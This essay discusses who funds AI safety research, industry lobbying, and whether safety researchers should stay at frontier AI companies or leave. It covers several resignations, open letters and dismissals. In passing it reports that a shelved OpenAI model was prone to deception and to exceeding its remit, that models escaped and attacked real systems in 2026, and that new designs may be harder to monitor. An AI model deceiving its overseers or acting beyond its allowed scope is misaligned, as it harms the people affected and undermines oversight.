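| Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for technical safety research | About $40 million planned | Mainly Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna |
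| Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years | Canadian government |
| The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute | £27 million by February 2026 | Governments, foundations and companies, including £5.6 million from OpenAI |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (US), 2023 | $20 million | NSF, with $5 million from Open Philanthropy |
| AI Safety Fund, 2023 | More than $10 million at launch | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several foundations |

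Anthropic expects to invest $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. That is an average of $200 million a year, more than any of these programmes has in total. Adding the programmes' amounts together would be misleading because they cover different years and kinds of work.

The share of funding that comes from AI companies depends on whether indirect ties count. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, while the British and Canadian government programmes get theirs from taxpayers. Some of the philanthropic money is indirectly tied to the companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and so was Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and another major funder of AI safety work. Two of the people who pay for outside scrutiny have therefore had a financial interest in one of the companies that outsiders scrutinise, though their grantees may have no contact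 with Anthropic.

#### Does the money change the findings?

Industry ties have been linked to researchers' conclusions in other fields. In 1998 Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on the health effects of passive smoking. Among reviews by people with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the rest. The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference.

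The evidence about AI is weaker. Casper and colleagues draw on a 2020 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla of computer science faculty at four leading universities. A large majority of those whose funding they could trace had at some point taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. This shows that the ties are common, but it doesn't show that they changed anyone's results. To show that, someone would have to compare funded and unfunded researchers' conclusions on the same question, as Barnes and Bero did.

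Funders may have more influence over which questions researchers ask. Casper and colleagues also cite a study of 100 influential machine learning papers from 2008 to 2019, which found that the papers emphasised performance far more often than users' rights or ethical principles. Academics might have preferred to work on performance anyway. But a company can influence the field without altering any results if it pays for ten studies of how to make models refuse dangerous requests and none of whether it should have released those models.

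Refusing all company money would end some useful projects. A fund can instead combine money from several companies with public money and let independent reviewers choose the projects. Researchers can also disclose their ties to companies.

### Lobbying and elections

Money also affects whether legislators act on the research. In the United States, organisations that lobby Congress have to report what they spend. OpenAI reported spending $260,000 in 2023, $1.76 million in 2024 and about $3 million in 2025. Anthropic also spent about $3 million in 2025, and Meta spent about $26 million, although Meta's figure covers all its lobbying, including on children's safety online.

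Election spending is larger. In August 2025 a political group called Leading the Future started with more than $100 million pledged by backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. It opposes state AI laws and wants a single, lighter national framework. By February 2026 Meta had put $65 million into its own political groups, mainly for state elections, according to the New York Times. That month Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour stronger AI safeguards.

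By these early figures, the groups that want lighter rules had about eight times as much money as Anthropic gave the other side, although Public First Action hoped to raise $50 million to $75 million in total. The largest known gift to the campaign for stricter rules came from Anthropic, which is itself a frontier AI company. Campaigners can reasonably accept the help, but a group that depends on Anthropic may find it harder to support a rule that Anthropic dislikes.

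The better-funded side doesn't always win. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on new state AI laws from a budget bill, although lobbyists for several large technology companies had wanted the ban. Spending may have more effect on details that few voters follow, such as whether a law requires an audit.

### Can outsiders manage with less?

Outsiders have often done good work with few resources, as Dai and colleagues did with public Reddit posts about ChatGPT. Having few chips can even help, because it pushes people towards simple methods that others have the means to check.

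Training small models has also become cheap. *Puro-2B* (2026), from a self-described "poor lab", reports training a language model with about two billion weights for less than $5,090. *It's All Training* (2026) presents a new training method that took 16,044 GPU-hours to develop and test, including failed attempts and other exploratory work. Both budgets are within reach of many university groups. However, *It's All Training* also relied on training examples from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its method was cheap partly because a frontier company had already paid to build a much stronger model.

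Open-weight models save outsiders even more, because someone else has already paid for the training. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model for cyberattack and defence tasks, the Chinese GLM-5.3, performed about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier. A university could not have trained GLM-5.3, but it can download the model and start work the same day.

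This help could stop, since companies could decide not to publish their weights and governments may restrict the most dangerous models. Researchers also can't tell from a model's weights how its developer trained it or what went wrong during training. To find out whether a change in training makes a model deceptive, they have to train it with and without the change, and only the companies can do that at frontier scale.

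## Should people who care about safety work inside the companies or outside?

Only frontier AI companies can run experiments on how a frontier model learns, which gives safety researchers a reason to work for them. On 8 October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an open letter urging them to leave. He says that safety work at the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He thinks the companies have made safety research a lower priority while pushing towards AI that can improve itself, and he doesn't expect governments to regulate them in time.

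He also concedes that people who stay have far more information and resources than the public and can use them to do good. He says he isn't judging them, and for much of the letter he asks only that they think honestly about their part in the race. But he then tells anyone who truly prioritises safety that it is time to leave, and suggests LawZero and similar organisations as an alternative because they need more people.

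Bengio is recruiting for his own nonprofit, which is too small to hire everyone he is addressing. He also gives the same advice to people with very different jobs. Someone who makes models more capable adds to the race much more directly than someone who tests them for deception. Two researchers who left Anthropic shortly before his letter show the difference.

### Why Coxon and Benton left

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026. Nolan reports that Coxon thinks OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon wrote that Anthropic's staff do understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first" because they think no rival would be as responsible. He told Time magazine that the mood among colleagues was "almost resignation",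 even among those who saw a decent chance of everything spiralling out of control.

Coxon told the Wall Street Journal that Anthropic's safety work was sincere, but that a company under pressure to race has to cut corners, according to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), a post on a software engineer's blog. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Giving up that money makes it hard to accuse him of exaggerating for gain, though it doesn't make his forecast more accurate.

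Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon's announcement. He thinks politicians are unlikely to restrain AI while the frontier is "invisible to everyone outside the companies", since a company could lose control of its systems without the public knowing. He joined METR, the nonprofit evaluator, to show that independent checks are possible. He hopes this will change companies' incentives so that they can deal with the risks.

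Benton gave up direct influence over one company's models for a chance to affect what every company has to reveal. About five weeks after he explained why, Anthropic gave METR staff access similar to an employee's. That is encouraging for his plan, but there is no sign that his move affected Anthropic's decision. The company had its own reasons to grant the access after the summer's escapes.

### What people can do only from inside

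Employees see new models months before anyone else. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises an Axios report from 24 November, based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most capable internal models could be safely released, and some people were asking whether to train new ones at all. Someone who had resigned in September would have had no part in that debate and might have learned of it only from the press.

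Insiders can also change a model directly. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explains that he left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in late 2025 to help design the character of Anthropic's Claude. Very few philosophers can help write the specification for an AI that millions of people use, rather than only publish essays on how an AI should behave.

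Current employees can also add weight to a warning, as two did after Coxon resigned. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, wrote that "Jacob is correct here" and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He thinks Anthropic is trying its best but doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. Their posts show that staff can publicly contradict reassuring accounts without leaving, at least at Anthropic and at their level, though neither man was arguing that people should stay. Hubinger has also asked members of an online forum what Anthropic should do differently, because looking for the company's mistakes was part of his team's job.

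Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, argues more directly for joining. Plenty of talented engineers want these jobs, so if you refuse one, someone equally good will take it and "won't care about existential risk". Insiders have more influence over decisions, and if they later resign, especially as a group, people will pay far more attention than if they had never joined. Halberstadt recommends announcing in advance what would make you leave.

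The claim about replacements is exaggerated for safety jobs, because the runners-up usually care about safety too. The point about resigning is stronger. Coxon's departure made news because he had spent three years training models at the two companies he was criticising.

#### Two weaknesses in the case for staying

*A frontier AI company should shut down*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that a company could spend its whole budget on safety and international coordination until the money ran out. It answers the argument about early access by pointing out that many kinds of safety research don't need frontier models. That is true of inventing methods, but checking the newest model requires access to it. A better reply is that embedded evaluators now see some unreleased models too, so employees are no longer the only people with early access.

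The other weakness is financial, because Carlsmith accepted shares in Anthropic. In the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked why someone whose work bears on Claude's safety should stand to lose huge sums if the conclusion is that more training would be unsafe. Carlsmith plans to manage his finances so that he could comfortably leave or see the shares lose value, but admits "some ongoing risk of distorting incentives". The reader's question was fair, and a company that wanted independent judgement from its safety staff could offer to pay them entirely in cash.

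### Does safety work help the companies go faster?

Some critics go further than Bengio and argue that safety researchers help speed up the race. A company can't easily sell a model that ignores instructions or lies to customers, so anyone who fixes these faults also removes an obstacle to release. Halberstadt describes this view but rejects it as a reason to boycott the jobs. The critics also doubt that present methods will work on superintelligence, and fear that by preventing small disasters, safety teams prevent the kind of shock that might persuade governments to stop the race.

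Defenders reply that some of what researchers learn now may apply to superintelligence. Even if it doesn't, it may let people safely use models a generation or two more advanced than they otherwise could, and use those models for alignment research.

The critics' argument about shocks is weaker than their argument about removing obstacles. The escapes of summer 2026 frightened people and legislators wrote bills, but Congress hasn't passed one. A safety researcher who lets a fault through, hoping the scandal will lead to a law, may therefore cause harm and get no law. The argument about removing obstacles applies to some projects much more than others. Teaching a model to follow instructions more reliably is close to ordinary product work. Building a test that the model may fail is much less like product work, because a failure gives managers a reason to delay the release. A researcher choosing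 between projects on the same team can ask whether success would probably make the next release earlier, later or just better understood.

### Should careful people strengthen the most careful company?

In June 2026 the machine learning researcher Andreas Kirsch argued for strengthening whichever company is best governed. Three weeks after Bengio's letter, the blogger Scott Alexander made a related argument in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), which opposes advice much like Bengio's, though it isn't a reply to him. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", the view that careful companies, and careful employees of any company, should stop regardless of what their rivals do.

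Alexander's first choice is a global pause, which he calls Plan A. If nobody can arrange one in time, he wants a backup, Plan C:

1. The companies that take alignment seriously get as far ahead of the others as they can.
2. When AI is on the brink of superintelligence, they agree to pause together.
3. They spend their lead on alignment research, with the help of the most advanced models ever built.
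4. They release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned, just before the careless companies catch up.

Alexander calls this plan dangerous but can't think of a better one if there is no pause. It needs strong alignment teams at the leading companies, so he thinks people who persuade those teams to quit are giving up the backup plan while making a pause little or no more likely.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts that a global pause probably won't happen and that many of the good outcomes would come from something like Plan C. But Mowshowitz thinks public resignations clearly work as warnings, and that a reasonable amount of stopping and speaking out would probably help both plans. Mowshowitz and Alexander therefore disagree more about the value of another resignation than about the outcome they would prefer.

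Vitalik Buterin (2026), co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, makes a harsher criticism in *Contra Scott on SURA*. He argues that Plan C amounts in practice to an open race for dominance, since in both cases people decide that they are the good guys and must therefore build the dangerous thing first. He would rather people followed rules that would still work if everyone adopted them. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes part of Alexander's reply. Alexander's first choice is a pause that includes governments and his second is a pause among the careful companies, though he accepts that the companies may fail to agree. This answers the charge that he wants dominance for its own sake, but the careful companies would still be racing until the pause began.

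#### Can a company race and still make peace?

Shaya Zarkesh, the former Anthropic team leader, explains why the second step of Plan C may be hard. Zarkesh worries that a company that races because it doesn't trust its rivals to lead has a reason to keep thinking badly of them, because thinking better of them would make its own racing harder to justify. Yet any agreement to slow down will depend on some trust between companies, since outside evaluators can't settle every ambiguity.

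Zarkesh sees a hopeful sign in OpenAI's decision in November to publish how well its base models predict text, which companies normally keep secret. Other companies could use such figures to agree on a pace. But Zarkesh notes that OpenAI may favour this measure because its models would score well, and that the figures are only a rough guide to how much harm a model could do. The letter asks everyone at Anthropic to question whether their company needs to distrust its rivals, though it doesn't tell them all to resign.

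The size of the lead matters too. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (2026), the pseudonymous LessWrong writer CA23 says Anthropic's commercial success helps it influence policy and that the company has probably improved some rivals' safety practices. But CA23 expects Anthropic to end up with a lead of less than a month.

In an invented example, a careful company is on course to reach the brink of superintelligence in January 2029, and its rivals in February. It pushes harder and they respond, so it arrives in July 2028 and they arrive in September. Its lead has grown from one month to two, but the rivals arrive five months earlier, so everyone has five months less to prepare. Alexander could reply that a month of research with the most advanced models is worth more than five months with weaker ones. That may be true for alignment research, but it is much less likely for writing a law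 or negotiating a treaty.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the rivals really respond like this. Zarkesh thinks they have, because Anthropic put pressure on OpenAI and Google, and because Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's outputs. If so, people who make models more capable have only a weak reason to strengthen the best company. Alignment researchers have a much better one, because their work could be useful whichever company leads and however long its lead is.

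### When have insiders changed a decision?

The clearest recent example is OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was more prone to deception than its predecessors and more likely to go beyond what it was supposed to do (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). Publicly, the company said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Jackson gives OpenAI credit but objects that a private company shouldn't be the one to decide. As long as private companies do decide, the quality of their safety staff matters a great deal.

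Employees can also have some effect by acting together. After the employees' statement *Pacing the Frontier* came out in July, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated their models' attacks on real systems. Nolan describes this as partly a response to the statement, so the attacks themselves were also a major reason. But OpenAI said it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than Astra on 28 August.

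Anthropic's record is just as mixed. Zarkesh praises it for delaying its next big training run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety, both of which required some sacrifice. But Anthropic also dropped its commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions, and reversed its decision to stop offering business customers a guarantee that it would keep none of their data. Zarkesh sees both as cases of safety policy giving way to competition.

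Earlier cases at OpenAI are less encouraging. In 2023 the company promised its superintelligence alignment team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. He said that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He then joined Anthropic, another frontier company.

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, which held the most formal power in the company, dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. Many of the employees stood to profit from a planned share sale that his removal had put in doubt. Staff can evidently overturn a board decision when nearly all of them threaten to go, but they won't necessarily use that power for safety.

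Leaving can also backfire. In 2021, researchers who had left OpenAI, largely over its approach to safety, founded Anthropic. Zarkesh now believes that Anthropic has significantly accelerated the AI race.

#### Why the public record is misleading

Resignations get far more attention than successes inside companies. Antonin reports that Coxon's announcement had more than 115 million views. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) reports that it reached the top of the Wall Street Journal's homepage and that dozens of politicians called for new rules. An employee who persuades a manager to repeat a safety test usually can't tell anyone outside the company. People who judge from the news will therefore tend to overestimate how much leaving achieves compared with staying.

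News coverage also misses quiet failures, such as when a manager ignores a warning and the employee who raised it stays and keeps quiet. Companies have good reason to announce successes such as the Astra decision, so the true success rate for insiders could be higher or lower than it looks. Embedded evaluators could help by recording how often safety staff object to a decision and what happens next.

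### Why did OpenAI dismiss three safety researchers?

In October 2026 OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The company cited a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026). It denied that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns or with speaking out.

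The three give their side in a letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, write that none of them believes they dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- **Korbak** was METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. The letter describes this work as unprecedented, with OpenAI developing its policies as it went along. Korbak told the Associated Press that the stated problem was how he had communicated with METR.
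- **Balesni** was working with other companies on promises to keep models' reasoning readable. According to the letter, he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- **Wang** had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She asked OpenAI to remove the access when she no longer needed it, but it didn't. She then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.

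They also deny leaking a story to The Information about new model designs that would be harder to monitor, and say the story damaged their work.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing OpenAI's findings and the policies in force at the time. The two accounts don't fully contradict each other, because OpenAI may really have acted over the handling of information while the researchers may have believed they were following the rules. A company that holds dangerous secrets needs to enforce rules about how information is handled.

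But whatever OpenAI's motive was, the dismissals can discourage other employees from speaking up. According to the letter, conduct that seemed normal one month became a reason for dismissal the next, so nobody knows what is allowed. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to write down how its employees may work with outside safety groups. This is their most useful request because it would also help the company, whoever was at fault in October. They also feared that OpenAI would use the case as an excuse to end its work with METR. That hasn't happened, since OpenAI named METR as one of four embedded assessors in November.

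### What do the law and contracts protect?

California's SB 53 goes further than most whistleblower laws because a report doesn't have to allege lawbreaking. It forbids frontier AI companies from punishing a protected employee for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The employee can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. The largest companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the company must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

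The law protects only staff who assess or manage the most serious risks. It probably wouldn't have covered Coxon, who trained models and in any case published his warning on social media. Korbak worked on safety, but the law doesn't protect employees who report to an outside evaluator like METR.

Employees elsewhere have different protections:

- **Britain:** workers can report a danger to anyone's health or safety and, under strict conditions, can go to the press. This matters for Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London.
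- **The EU:** since August 2026 its general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act. They protect people who go public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if the danger to the public is imminent.
- **The United States:** federal law protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when its shares began trading in November 2026, and it could apply if the company misled investors about safety.

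A US Senate bill from May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect a wider range of AI workers who report dangers.

Contracts can stop people from criticising a company even where the law allows it. In May 2024 Vox revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing employees to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he thought this would cost him most of his family's wealth. After the story appeared, OpenAI dropped the threat and released former staff from the promise, partly because Kokotajlo's refusal had become public.

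Anthropic had used similar promises less widely. In a statement reproduced in *Habryka’s Shortform Feed*, the company said that it had included them in severance agreements and some contracts outside the United States, but that nobody had ever risked losing vested shares for criticising it. It also said that it was removing the terms and would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. Staff still can't publish trade secrets, and at many companies they need approval before talking to journalists. Anyone who leaves also forfeits unvested shares, as Coxon did.

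### Who should stay, and who should leave?

Nobody has measured which choice does more good, so any advice depends on argument and a handful of cases. These suggest different answers for different jobs:

| Person | Usually the better choice | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher who makes models more capable | Leave, or move to a safety team | Real authority to slow or redirect the work |
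| Safety researcher who needs unreleased models or training records | Stay, or join an embedded evaluator | The company withholds the access or ignores the results |
| Safety researcher who can work on open-weight models | Work outside | No outside employer can pay for the necessary computing power |
| Senior employee with a say over releases | Stay, and decide in advance what would justify resigning | The company overrules them on a danger they consider unacceptable |
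| Newcomer whose only safety offer is from a company | Join the safety team | The job turns out to be mostly product work |

Senior people have more influence whether they stay or resign. A head of safety systems can help stop a launch, and would make headlines by resigning. A junior researcher can do neither as easily, so the skills they would gain and the quality of their alternative matter more. Coxon is a partial exception. He was not famous, but he had worked at two leading companies, he gave up money, and senior colleagues immediately confirmed what he said. Later resignations may attract less attention as the public gets used to them.

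What someone would do after leaving matters as much as the job they leave. Benton moved to an evaluator, but a safety researcher who quietly takes a job unrelated to AI gives up influence for little in return.

People can also move between the two during their careers. Balesni helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI, and Wang led a team at the UK AI Security Institute between two periods at OpenAI. People who have worked on both sides know which records an evaluator should ask for and which excuses to distrust. They may still own shares in a former employer, so an evaluator that hires them should either ask them to sell the shares or not assign them work on that company.
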